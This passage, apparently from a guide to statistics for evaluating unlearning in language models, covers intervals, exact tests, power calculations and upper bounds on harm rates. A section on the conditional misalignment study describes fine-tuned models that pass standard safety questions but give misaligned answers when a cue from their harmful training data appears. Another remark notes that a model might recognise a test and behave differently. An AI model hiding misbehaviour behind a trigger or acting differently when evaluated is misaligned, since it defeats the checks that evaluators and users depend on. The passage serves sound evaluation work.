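|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic formula | 4.0 | 0.45 to 36 |
| Logarithmic formula after adding 0.5 to each count | 3.0 | 0.47 to 19 |
| Koopman score interval | 4.0 | 0.60 to 27 |
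| Exact conditional interval (for the odds ratio) | 4.0 | 0.40 to about 200 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 2.8 | 0.56 to 22 |
| Bayesian, prior worth half a harmful response | 3.5 | 0.59 to 43 |

All of the intervals include 1, so by any of these methods the data don't show that the two models' harm rates differ. But the upper limit varies tenfold between methods, so anyone who quotes an upper limit for a ratio based on five harmful responses should say which method produced it.

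statsmodels, a Python library, has a function that calculates intervals for the difference, ratio and odds ratio, including score intervals. psiaims' *Confidence Intervals for Independent Proportions in R* lists R packages that do the same and advises against the Wald interval.

### Bayesian intervals

The last two rows of the table come from Bayesian calculations, which start with a prior distribution for each model's harm rate and update it with the data. With a uniform prior, every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely beforehand. After $x$ harmful responses out of $n$, the updated distribution for the rate $\theta$ is

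$$\theta\sim\text{Beta}(1+x,\;1+n-x)$$

The evaluator draws several thousand values from each model's harm-rate distribution, calculates the difference or ratio for each pair of draws, and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the results. The same draws give the probability that one model has the higher harm rate. With 4 harmful outputs from the unlearned model and 1 from the reference, the probability that the unlearned model's true harm rate is higher is 89%.

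*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends Bayesian intervals for small evaluations. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies normal approximations. In simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions, normal-approximation intervals for the difference between two models contained the true value too rarely when samples were small. Intervals derived from Fisher's exact test were too wide, so they contained it too often. The Bayesian intervals contained it at close to the intended rate.

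The comparison by Bowyer and colleagues favors the Bayesian intervals because the true rates were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, as the prior assumes. A Bayesian interval has the right coverage on average whenever the prior matches the process that generated the rates. When they repeated the simulations with rates that didn't match the prior, the Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than the normal approximation. But a uniform prior is implausible for a model after safety training, because it makes a harm rate above 50% as likely as one below.

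With 1,000 responses, the prior has little influence on the difference between the rates but a large influence on the ratio. A uniform prior effectively adds one harmful and one harmless response to each model's data, so harmful counts of 4 and 1 become 5 and 2. Using a prior that adds only half a response of each kind raises the upper limit for the ratio from 22 to 43, but raises the probability that the unlearned model is worse only from 89% to 91%. An evaluator who uses this method for a ratio should show the result for at least two priors.

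### Adding 0.5 to empty cells

The logarithmic formula fails when either model has no harmful responses, because it divides by zero. The traditional remedy is a continuity correction, which adds 0.5 to the counts.

Suppose the unlearned model had given no harmful responses and the starting model 50, an observed reduction of 100%. After the correction, the estimate is 99%, with an interval from 84% to 99.94%, which excludes the observed reduction. Fagerland and colleagues warn of this defect and also found that, in some cases, the corrected interval contains the true ratio much less often than it should. The Koopman interval needs no correction and runs from 92% to 100%.

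Unequal sample sizes cause a worse problem. Suppose an evaluator draws 10,000 responses from the unlearned model and 1,000 from the reference model, and none is harmful. These results give no evidence about which model is worse. But adding 0.5 to both counts gives rates of 0.005% and 0.05%, so the unlearned model appears ten times safer only because its sample is ten times larger.

*Inclusion of zero total event trials in meta-analyses maintains analytic consistency* describes two alternatives that Sweeting and colleagues proposed in 2004. One makes each group's correction proportional to the reciprocal of the other group's size. In the example, the unlearned model would get 0.91 and the reference 0.09, which makes the corrected rates equal and the ratio 1. If the two models have equal sample sizes, this method is the same as adding 0.5 to each. The other sets the corrections using the average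 effect in the rest of a meta-analysis, so it works only if some of the other studies have events in both groups.

The way an analysis handles zero counts can change its conclusion. *Inclusion of zero total event trials in meta-analyses maintains analytic consistency* reanalysed trials of heparin for preventing blood clots in the lungs. The benefit was statistically significant when the analysis left out trials with no events in either group, but not when it included them using the first of Sweeting and colleagues' corrections. *Methods for meta-analysis and meta-regression of binomial data* notes more generally that a correction can outweigh sparse data.

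Adding 0.5 to the counts can work well. *Compbdt*, a paper on software for comparing diagnostic tests, cites a comparison of 73 intervals for a ratio of two proportions in which an approximate score interval with this correction performed best. The correction causes problems mainly when it is combined with the logarithmic formula or when the corrected ratio is presented as an estimate. It is better to report a count of zero as zero and use an interval that works with zero counts.

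### Fisher's exact test

An interval shows whether the data are compatible with no difference, but many readers also expect a p-value. Fisher's exact test is usually used for small counts. It treats the total number of harmful responses as fixed and calculates the probability that chance alone would divide them between the two models at least this unevenly.

The unlearned and reference models gave five harmful responses between them. If the models were equally harmful, each of the five would be about equally likely to have come from either, like five tosses of a coin. The chance that at least four came from the unlearned model is 6/32, or 19%. Doubling this to allow for a difference in either direction gives a p-value of 0.37. For 50 harmful responses against 4, the p-value is about 2 in 100 billion.

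The coin-tossing comparison also shows how many harmful responses a significant result requires. With large samples of equal size, the two-sided p-value for $x$ harmful responses against none is

$$2\left(\tfrac12\right)^x$$

The p-value is 0.0625 when the starting model gives five harmful responses and the unlearned model gives none, and 0.031 when the counts are six and none. If the starting model gives fewer than six harmful responses, the reduction will therefore not be significant at the 0.05 level by this test, even if unlearning removed the harm completely and however many responses the evaluator draws.

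Other tests are less strict. The table compares p-values for 1,000 responses per model.

| Harmful responses | Fisher's exact test | Mid-p version | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 against 0 | 0.12 | 0.062 | 0.045 |
| 5 against 0 | 0.062 | 0.031 | 0.025 |
| 6 against 0 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| 4 against 1 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

If two equally harmful models are tested on the same number of prompts and give four harmful responses in total, all four will come from the same model about one time in eight. A 4-to-0 split is therefore fairly weak evidence that the models differ, even though the normal approximation makes it significant at the 5% level.

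### Less conservative tests

At the 5% level, Fisher's test gives false alarms at most 5% of the time. With rare events, the actual false alarm rate is much lower. If two models both have a true harm rate of 0.4% and the evaluator samples 1,000 responses from each, the test will wrongly find a difference about 1.8% of the time. This also makes the test more likely to miss real differences.

A mid-p value counts only half the probability of the observed result, plus the full probability of more extreme ones. In the same situation, it gives a false alarm about 3.8% of the time. Its false alarm rate isn't guaranteed to stay within 5%, but according to Fay and Hunsberger it usually does.

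Barnard's and Boschloo's tests keep the guarantee and recover some of the lost power. They don't treat the total number of harmful responses as fixed. The p-value is the highest probability of data at least as extreme as those observed, across every harm rate that the two models might share. Barnard's test ranks the possible results step by step, starting from the most extreme. Boschloo's test ranks them by their Fisher p-values and is never less powerful than Fisher's test.

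The choice of test can decide whether a result counts as significant. Fagerland and colleagues discuss a trial in which 7 of 34 children survived for 24 hours after a standard dose of epinephrine and 1 of 34 after a high dose. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.054, a Barnard-type test gives 0.028 and a mid-p test gives 0.030.

Statisticians disagree about whether a test should treat the total number of events as fixed, as Fisher's test does. Fay and Hunsberger report that the statistician Frank Yates argued for fixing it because the total gives almost no information about which group has the higher rate. On this view, the lower power of Fisher's test matters less than it seems, because researchers should report the p-value itself and not just whether it falls below 0.05. The alternatives can also behave oddly. In one of Fay and Hunsberger's examples, a Barnard-type test gives a p-value of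 0.0496 for 5 out of 9 against 7 out of 7, and adding one more observation to the second group raises the p-value whether that observation is a success or a failure.

Fay and Hunsberger recommend Fisher's test for quick calculations, a Boschloo-type test that ranks results by their mid-p values for more power, and the mid-p test if a strict guarantee isn't essential. They also warn that software may calculate a p-value and a confidence interval by different methods. R and SAS do this by default for Fisher's test, so the p-value can be below 0.05 even when the interval includes the value for no difference.

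For unlearning, Fisher's test is a reasonable default when the counts are clearly different, because it is conservative. When the result is close to the significance threshold, a Boschloo-type test is preferable, provided the evaluator chose it in advance. Running all of these tests and reporting the smallest p-value would make false positives more likely.

### When both models answer the same prompts

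All the tests so far treat the two models' responses as independent samples. In the running example, both models answered the same 200 prompts, and a paired test can take this into account. McNemar's test uses only the prompts on which exactly one model gave any harmful responses. Of the 18 prompts that drew at least one harmful response from the starting model, 16 drew none from the unlearned model. No prompt drew harmful responses from the unlearned model alone.

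If unlearning had no effect, each of these 16 changes would be equally likely to go either way. The exact two-sided p-value is

$$2\left(\tfrac12\right)^{16}\approx0.00003$$

Fisher's test on the same data without the pairing (18 of 200 prompts against 2 of 200) gives a p-value of about 0.0003. McNemar's test also doesn't treat five responses to one prompt as independent, because each prompt counts once. But it doesn't account for how many of the five were harmful, so a prompt that went from five harmful responses to one would count as unchanged.

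The exact test cannot give a p-value below 0.05 unless at least six prompts change in the same direction. The unlearned model produced harmful outputs on two prompts and the reference on one, so the p-value for that comparison is 1.0, whether or not the reference's prompt is one of the unlearned model's two.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend against ever using the exact McNemar test because it is so conservative. They examined 9,595 combinations of sample size, event rate and correlation, with up to 100 pairs. At the 5% level, the exact test's false alarm rate averaged 2% and never reached 4%, while the mid-p version's averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. Both versions give very strong evidence for 16 changes against none, but for seven against one, the exact p-value is 0.070 and the mid-p value is 0.039.

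A permutation test can use the pairing without reducing each prompt to yes or no. The evaluator swaps the two models' sets of five responses for a random subset of prompts. Each set stays together, so the test accounts for the similarity among its responses. The test works for mean severity as well as for harm rates. Shuffling individual responses between the models would ignore this similarity, and with yes-or-no labels it would reproduce Fisher's test.

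### How many responses a comparison needs

The power of a test is the probability that it will detect a real difference of a given size. A standard approximation for the number of independent responses per model is

$$n=\frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

For a one-sided test at the 5% level, $z_\alpha$ is 1.645, and for 80% power, $z_\beta$ is 0.842. Suppose unlearning reduces a harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. The first factor is 6.18, the sum in square brackets is 0.014875 and the squared difference is 0.000025, so the evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts per model. A two-sided test needs about 4,670 per model.

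The required number grows quickly as harm becomes rarer. These figures are for detecting a halving with a one-sided test:

| Starting harm rate | Responses needed per model | Expected harmful responses, starting against unlearned |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 711 | 36 against 18 |
| 1% | 3,679 | 37 against 18 |
| 0.1% | about 37,100 | 37 against 19 |

The last column is nearly constant, which gives a rule of thumb. To reliably detect a halving of the harm rate, the evaluator needs enough responses to expect about 37 harmful ones from the starting model. Detecting a larger reduction takes far fewer responses.

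Kaur simulated 8,000 comparisons for each of eight existing evaluation suites to calculate their power to detect a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, using a one-sided test at the 5% level.

| Suite | Prompts | Power |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% |

None of the eight suites reached 80% power. If a method halved a 1% harm rate, an evaluator using AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, would miss the improvement more than three times out of four. The evaluator would expect about five harmful responses from AdvBench's 520 prompts before unlearning and two or three after. The suites have more power when harm is more common, and half of them had adequate power at a starting rate of 8%.

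Kaur's calculation takes only the number of prompts from each suite and assumes the harm rates. Two of the suites don't measure harmful outputs. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe questions that test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is multiple choice. The figures are best read as the power of any evaluation with that many independent prompts. Kaur also points out that it is easier to show that one model's harm rate is below some limit, and a suite too small for comparisons may be large enough for that.

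Kaur's calculation also assumes that the two models' results are unrelated, which tends to overstate the number of prompts needed to evaluate unlearning. In the most favourable case, every prompt that draws harm after unlearning also drew it before, so all the changes are improvements. A one-sided exact McNemar test then needs only five changed prompts to reach significance, and running both models on about 1,350 prompts would give 80% power. Real evaluations will usually need between 1,350 and 3,679 prompts, because a prompt with a small chance of drawing a harmful response can draw one from either model by luck.

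The comparison with the reference model is much harder to settle. If the true harm rates are 0.4% and 0.1%, as the running example suggests, Fisher's two-sided test with 1,000 responses per model would be significant only about 10% of the time. Reaching 80% power would take over 4,000 responses per model. Most evaluations of this size would therefore show no significant difference between an unlearned model and its reference, even if the unlearned model produces harmful outputs four times as often.

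Published studies of safety training have similar limits. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which tests safety training in many languages, reports 95% intervals of about 1.5 to 4 percentage points for its multilingual averages and wider ones for its English results, which rest on at most 200 prompts. When it rescored a subsample with other judges, differences of less than two points did not appear consistently. A model with a 1% harm rate can improve by at most one point, which is smaller than those differences.

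### Choosing what to report

An evaluator should report the absolute and relative effects alongside the raw counts. For the running example, the report could read: "Harmful responses fell from 50 of 1,000 to 4 of 1,000, a drop of 4.6 percentage points (95% interval 3.3 to 6.2) and a reduction of 92% (79% to 97%)." The first interval uses Newcombe's method and the second uses Koopman's. Both would need to be wider to account for the clustering of harm within prompts.

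The percentage reduction is a good headline summary of how well a method works when the starting model gave many harmful responses, perhaps 30 or more. When it gave only a few, or when both models being compared are nearly harmless, the risk difference should be the headline figure. A ratio of 4 based on five harmful responses is likely to mislead even readers who see its interval. Someone deciding whether to deploy the model needs the absolute figures either way.

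The odds ratio is worth reporting only when it comes from a regression that adjusts for a variable such as prompt topic, and the two harm rates should appear beside it. If the models answered the same prompts, the evaluator should also publish how many prompts went from a harmful output to a harmless one and how many went the other way, because readers can't compute a paired test from the two totals.

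## What a result of zero harmful outputs shows

The reference model in the running example gave one harmful response in 1,000, but it could have given none by chance. A model with a true harm rate of 0.1% gives no harmful responses in 1,000 more than a third of the time. A result of zero therefore doesn't show that the true rate is 0%, but the evaluator can use it to calculate an upper limit on that rate.

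### The rule of three

If each response independently has probability $p$ of being harmful, the chance that all $n$ responses are harmless is $(1-p)^n$. This chance falls as $p$ rises. A one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which it has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the bound is about $3/n$. With 1,000 responses, none of them harmful, the bound is 0.3%. If the true rate were any higher, the evaluator would see at least one harmful response in more than 95% of such tests.

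This is the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it, for samples larger than 30, to surgeons who read about an operation with no complications or who have not yet had a disaster themselves.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a well-known medical example. A dye used in X-ray imaging causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new dye has caused none in 167. The upper bound on the new dye's risk is 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old one, so this result does not show that the new dye is safer.

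The bound needs adjusting when an evaluator tests many kinds of harm and reports on whichever came out clean. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, give a simple version for $M$ categories, which holds for all the clean ones at once with 95% confidence:

$$\frac{\ln(M/0.05)}{n}$$

Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 responses for each of ten categories and seven have no harmful responses. The bound for those seven is 0.53% instead of 0.3%. $M$ has to be ten, because counting only the clean categories would ignore the fact that the data selected them. (Colombi and colleagues also derive tighter bounds that use the counts in the other categories.)

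### Three intervals for one harm rate

When the count is above zero, the evaluator needs a lower limit as well. Three intervals are common.

The usual exact interval is the Clopper–Pearson interval. The upper limit of the 95% interval is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing the observed count or fewer, and the lower limit is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing the observed count or more. The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is.

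The Wilson interval, whose formula appeared in the comparison of two models, uses a normal approximation. It contains every possible true rate for which the observed count is within 1.96 standard errors of the count expected at that rate. The standard error is calculated from the possible rate, not from the observed one, so the interval still has a sensible width when the observed rate is zero.

The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. Its prior is worth half a harmful response and half a harmless one, so after $x$ harmful responses out of $n$ the interval is the middle 95% of

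$$\text{Beta}\left(x+\tfrac12,\;n-x+\tfrac12\right)$$

By convention its lower limit is zero when $x$ is zero. The table shows two-sided 95% intervals for 1,000 independent responses, with the textbook Wald interval for comparison.

| Method | 0 harmful | 1 harmful | 4 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 0 to 0.37% | 0.003% to 0.56% | 0.11% to 1.02% |
| Wilson | 0 to 0.38% | 0.02% to 0.56% | 0.16% to 1.02% |
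| Jeffreys | 0 to 0.25% | 0.01% to 0.47% | 0.14% to 0.95% |
| Wald | 0 to 0 | −0.10% to 0.30% | 0.01% to 0.79% |

The Clopper–Pearson upper limit for zero harmful outputs is 0.37% here rather than 0.30% because a two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Evaluators can report either figure if they choose it beforehand and state which one they used.

The first three methods nearly agree at four harmful responses, but at zero the Jeffreys limit is about a third lower than the others, which is a little optimistic. If the true rate were just above 0.25%, all 1,000 responses would be harmless about 8% of the time, and the Jeffreys interval would then miss the true rate. The Wilson interval's lower limit can be too high. If the true rate were just below 0.018%, at least one response would be harmful about 16% of the time, and the lower limit would then be above the true rate.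 This error is less worrying for a safety claim because it overstates the harm.

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for samples of up to 40. For larger samples they recommend the Agresti–Coull interval, which adds two successes and two failures and then applies the Wald formula, because it is simple and the three intervals are very similar. The intervals differ more when events are very rare. With no harmful responses in 1,000, the Agresti–Coull interval runs from below zero to 0.48%. When a test finds no harmful responses, Clopper–Pearson seems the best choice, because its guarantee of at least the stated coverage matters more than the usual complaint that it is too wide.

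Winkler and colleagues object to the practice of quoting a cautious upper limit. They show that supposedly neutral priors disagree when the count is zero, and that all of them are unrealistic for rare events. For the new dye they suggest a prior centred on the old dye's risk, which lowers the 95% limit from 1.8% to 0.11%. They also point out that a cautious number can stop being cautious when used in a further calculation. The newborn daughter of one of them tested positive for a rare disorder, in a screening programme that had given about 13,000 correct negatives and no earlier positives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false positive rate gives her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, while using their best estimate of that rate gives her a 5.3% chance.

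The same problem arises in unlearning. If an evaluator takes 0.3% as the rate of a reference model that gave no harmful responses, an unlearned model with a rate of 0.4% will look almost as good. A high limit for the reference therefore favours the unlearned model. An informative prior is harder to recommend for a published safety result, though, because the developer who chooses the prior usually wants the model to pass. Winkler and colleagues' limit is about one-sixteenth of the limit that the data alone support.

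### The normal approximation and the bootstrap

The Wald interval has zero width at zero events because its standard error, $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, is zero when the observed rate $\hat p$ is zero. The bootstrap interval also has zero width, because every resample of 1,000 zeros contains only zeros, no matter how many resamples are drawn. With one harmful response out of 1,000, the bootstrap gives an interval from 0 to 0.3%, but its upper limit is only about half the Clopper–Pearson limit.

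Bowyer and colleagues also simulated evaluations of a single model. They ran 200 simulated evaluations at each of 100 true success rates, again drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, for each test size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Even with 100 questions, the 95% normal-approximation interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals from 10,000 resamples were also too narrow. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior contained the true rate close to 95% of the time, and the Clopper–Pearson interval was wider than necessary. Zero-width intervals also occurred in real results, on a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics competition.

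Many evaluators routinely use the normal approximation on the grounds that the central limit theorem justifies it in large samples. Bowyer and colleagues accept that it works for benchmarks with thousands of examples, but argue that the better methods are just as easy to apply and no worse in large samples. They also argue that nobody can say in advance how large a sample needs to be, and they deliberately avoid naming a minimum.

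When harm is rare, even "thousands" of responses can be too few for a Wald interval. Only about 1% of the rates in the main simulation would have been below 1%, so the 92.5% figure mostly describes much more common outcomes. At a true harm rate of 0.1%, a 95% Wald interval from 1,000 responses contains the true rate only about 63% of the time, mainly because a sample with no harmful responses gives an interval of 0 to 0. With 5,000 responses, this rises only to about 87%. The interval's coverage depends mainly on the expected number of harmful responses, which is just five in 5,000 at that rate.

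The Wald interval also does not improve steadily with more data. Brown and colleagues found that, at a true rate of 0.5%, its coverage rises to 94.5% with 591 observations and drops to 79.2% with 592. Coverage drops because, at 592, the upper limit of the interval for a single event falls just below 0.5%, and a single event occurs about 15% of the time. Coverage recovers to 94.8% at 953 observations and then falls to 85.2% at 954.

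### How much a clean result should change one's mind

Kaur calls $(1-p)^n$ the false-certification probability, the chance that a model with an unacceptable true harm rate $p$ will produce no harmful outputs on $n$ prompts. At a true rate of 1 in 1,000, this probability is 73.1% with 313 prompts, 59.4% with 520 (the size of AdvBench) and 12.2% with 2,100. Getting it below 5% takes 2,995 prompts.

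The 59.4% is not the probability that a model with a clean result is unsafe. To get anywhere near that, the evaluator also has to ask how often an acceptable model would produce the same result. Suppose a rate of 0.05% would be acceptable. A model with that rate passes the 520-prompt test 77.1% of the time, not much more often than the unacceptable one. Kaur measures the strength of the evidence by the ratio of the two probabilities. If $p_u$ is the unacceptable rate and $p_s$ the acceptable one, this likelihood ratio is

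$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

For zero harmful outputs in 520 prompts, the likelihood ratio here is 0.77. The evaluator multiplies the prior odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio, so a prior probability of 50% should fall to about 44%. If the unsafe rate were 1% and the safe rate 0.5%, the ratio would be 0.073 and the same prior would fall to about 7%.

Rearranging the formula gives the number of independent trials, all without a harmful output, needed to produce a given shift. In this table, the acceptable rate is always half the unacceptable rate.

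| Standard | Unacceptable rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of the unacceptable rate fall by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| False certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Kaur bases the choice of row on how serious a mistake would be. A regulator who starts at even odds that the model is unsafe, and who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, needs those odds to fall by a factor of 100. If the unacceptable rate is 1%, that takes 915 clean trials, which is practical. If it is 0.01%, it takes over 92,000. If 100,000 trials is the most anyone can run, a clean result cannot halve the odds once the unacceptable rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, and the evaluator needs other methods for estimating very small rates.

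The number of clean trials required also depends on the acceptable rate. If the unacceptable rate is 0.1%, a tenfold shift takes 4,602 clean trials when the acceptable rate is 0.05%, but only about 2,560 when it is 0.01%. Rates that differ only by a factor of two are hard to tell apart with any test. An evaluator using this method should therefore state both rates and be able to defend them.

#### A clean result against a single failure

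Kaur shows that zero harmful outputs can be stronger evidence than one harmful output, although people often assume the opposite. Which is stronger depends on the acceptable and unacceptable rates. With 520 prompts and an acceptable rate half the unacceptable one, zero harmful outputs is the stronger evidence if the unacceptable rate is above 1.33 in 1,000, and one harmful output is stronger if it is below. This threshold is inversely proportional to the number of prompts.

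If the unacceptable rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, finding no harmful outputs in 520 lowers the odds of the unacceptable rate by a factor of 14. Finding one lowers them by a factor of about 7, because the unacceptable rate predicts about five harmful outputs and the acceptable rate between two and three. According to Kaur, a single failure starts to count in the model's favour at twice the crossing rate, or 2.67 in 1,000. There is therefore only a narrow range, between the crossing rate and twice that rate, where a single failure counts against the model but is weaker evidence than a clean result. For rarer harms, one failure at most doubles the odds of the unacceptable rate.

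A reproducible harmful output proves that the model can produce that output, while a result of zero harmful outputs is almost no evidence of whether it can.

#### Testing the test

The same calculation applies to a skilled tester who adapts each prompt to the last answer, if the whole campaign is counted as one trial. If a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed campaign lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 9. If it would instead succeed against 85% of safe models, even five failed campaigns would lower the odds by a factor of less than 9. These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements. How much a failed attack shows therefore depends on the attack's success rate against safe models as well as unsafe ones.

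Kaur recommends measuring a procedure on a model that is known to have the harmful capability. In an unlearning study, this can be the starting model. In the running example, the starting model gave 50 harmful responses to the 200 prompts, so getting none after unlearning would be very strong evidence that something had changed. If the starting model had also given no harmful responses, the same result would show nothing about unlearning.

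Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is old and elementary and that the harm rates are assumptions based on sparse published estimates. The probability that a procedure will elicit harmful output from an acceptable model is especially hard to estimate. The results also require approximately independent trials. Clustering makes a clean result more likely at any given harm rate, so 1,000 clean responses to 200 prompts support a weaker bound than the 0.3% for 1,000 independent trials. Kaur considers the most important open question to be whether adaptive testing needs far fewer trials than the table suggests. A clean result would also be weaker evidence if the model recognised the test and behaved differently.

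### The bound covers only the prompts tested

Testing more responses lowers the upper bound on the harm rate, but the bound still applies only to the kind of prompts in the test. Kaur argues this with a hypothetical model that is harmful only on a certain type of prompt, which is almost absent from the test but common among users. A test of any size can find no harmful outputs from this model even though it produces them frequently in use. To apply the bound to users, the evaluator has to assume something about how their prompts relate to the test prompts.

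The assumption is doubtful for common benchmarks. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts had a textual similarity of about 0.18 to each other but only about 0.06 to the users' queries. The comparison covers only ordinary use, and the benchmarks may resemble real attackers' prompts much more closely. Kaur knows of no large public collection of such prompts that could be used to check.

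In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show how a model can pass a standard test and still misbehave. They studied training methods meant to prevent or remove emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour spreads from narrow training to unrelated questions. In most experiments they trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on harmful data, applied one of the methods, and sampled 100 answers to each of eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. They then asked the same questions, or close variants, with a feature of the harmful training data added. For models trained on insecure code, this was usually an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

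| Model and training | Misaligned answers, standard questions | With a cue from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with harmless chat | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 harmless chats | 0.1% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | near zero | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes among harmless recipes | 0% | up to 8.7% on one question |

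The cues do not seem to cause the misbehaviour on their own. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with the Python instruction, and versions of GPT-4.1 trained on secure code gave almost none with the teaching cue.

The results for mixed data are by far the strongest, with rates above 20% averaged over three training runs. The fish result rests on fewer answers. Zero in 100 answers is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. The 8.7% on a question about a fishing trip is therefore clearly higher than the rate for the standard version of that question, but the 1.4% on a question about a seafood dinner party may not be. The third row is the closest to unlearning, because the harmless training came afterwards as a repair, but its result is the weakest. Dubiński and colleagues describe the rate with the cue as ten times higher, although the rounded figures give a factor of about four.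 With 2,400 answers per condition, 0.41% is only about ten answers. The effect also varies between models. The teaching cue produced a rate of 7.1% in GPT-4.1 but 0.3% in GPT-4o.

None of these methods is unlearning in the sense used here, so the study does not show that unlearned models behave this way. However, it shows that repeating a standard test more times would not reveal the problem. Suppose 1% of users' prompts contained a cue that made a model misbehave 22.3% of the time, and the model was otherwise harmless. Its overall harm rate would be about 0.22%. A random sample of 1,000 user prompts would have about an 89% chance of producing at least one harmful output, but the eight standard questions would produce none, even with a million answers to each.

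An evaluator of unlearning usually knows what the harmful training data looked like, and can test its cues by adding a second set of prompts that copies the data's format, subject and system prompt. The evaluator should run the starting, unlearned and reference models on both sets, and give a separate count of harmful outputs and upper bound on the rate for each model on each set. Pooling the sets would hide a failure confined to one of them, and the pooled rate would depend on how many prompts of each kind the evaluator happened to write.

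## Matching a reference model or staying below a limit

An upper bound shows how high a harm rate could be, but an evaluator also needs a standard for whether unlearning has succeeded. The evaluator can require the unlearned model to behave like the reference model, or require its harm rate to stay below a stated limit, whatever the reference model does. Pan and colleagues' unlearned model was far less harmful than its reference model, so it could meet a low limit and still fail to match the reference.

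### Forget quality on TOFU

The best-known measure of a match comes from the benchmark of invented authors that Maini, Feng and colleagues introduced in *TOFU* (2024). It has 20 questions about each author, and models have to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. For each question about a forgotten author, the evaluator calculates a truth ratio, with probabilities adjusted for the length of the answer:

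$$\text{truth ratio}=\frac{\text{average probability of five wrong answers}}{\text{probability of a reworded correct answer}}$$

A model that retains information about the author assigns a much higher probability to the correct answer than to the wrong ones, so its truth ratios are low. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the two models' truth ratios. For each possible value, it computes the share of questions whose truth ratio is at or below that value under each model. Its statistic $D$ is the largest gap between the two shares.

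The benchmark's "forget quality" is the p-value of this test. Maini and colleagues interpret a high p-value as strong forgetting and use 0.05 as the threshold. None of the four methods they tried reached this threshold when forgetting two authors, and the models that scored well after forgetting more authors had become unusable. *TULIP* (2026) still defines forget quality this way.

A p-value is a poor effect size because it depends on the number of questions as well as on the gap. With $n$ questions, as *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) notes, it is approximately

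$$p\approx2e^{-nD^2}$$

The approximation is good for small p-values. The table uses the full formula, which has further terms.

| Authors to forget | Questions | Forget quality if $D$ is 0.15 | Largest $D$ that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.02 | 0.135 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.0002 | 0.095 |

A gap from the reference model that easily passes the test when it covers two authors fails badly when it covers twenty. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) makes this point about its own results, in which every method scored worse with ten authors than with two.

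*Nullify* (2026) reports forget qualities of 0.96 for ten authors and 0.58 for twenty, and concludes that its method makes the model indistinguishable from the reference. Working backwards from the formula, the gaps were about 0.050 and 0.055. The method therefore did almost equally well in both cases, which the p-values hide. Both gaps are small, and reporting them directly would have been more informative. (For ranking methods on the same questions, p-values do no harm, because a smaller gap always gives a higher one.)

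Forget quality would work even worse on harm labels. With yes-or-no labels, $D$ is the difference between the two harm rates. For the starting and reference models in the running example (50 harmful responses against 1), $D$ is 0.049 and the p-value is 0.18, so the starting model would pass before any unlearning. The test is meant for data without ties, but nearly all the values here are tied.

Failing to find a difference between two models is not evidence that they are the same, whichever test is used. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) treats any p-value of at least 0.05 as a sign of good forgetting. Under that rule, a model can pass simply because the evaluation is small. If an evaluator drew only 40 responses from each model, the starting model would be expected to give two harmful ones and the reference none. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.49 for those counts, so the starting model would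 pass.

### FADE

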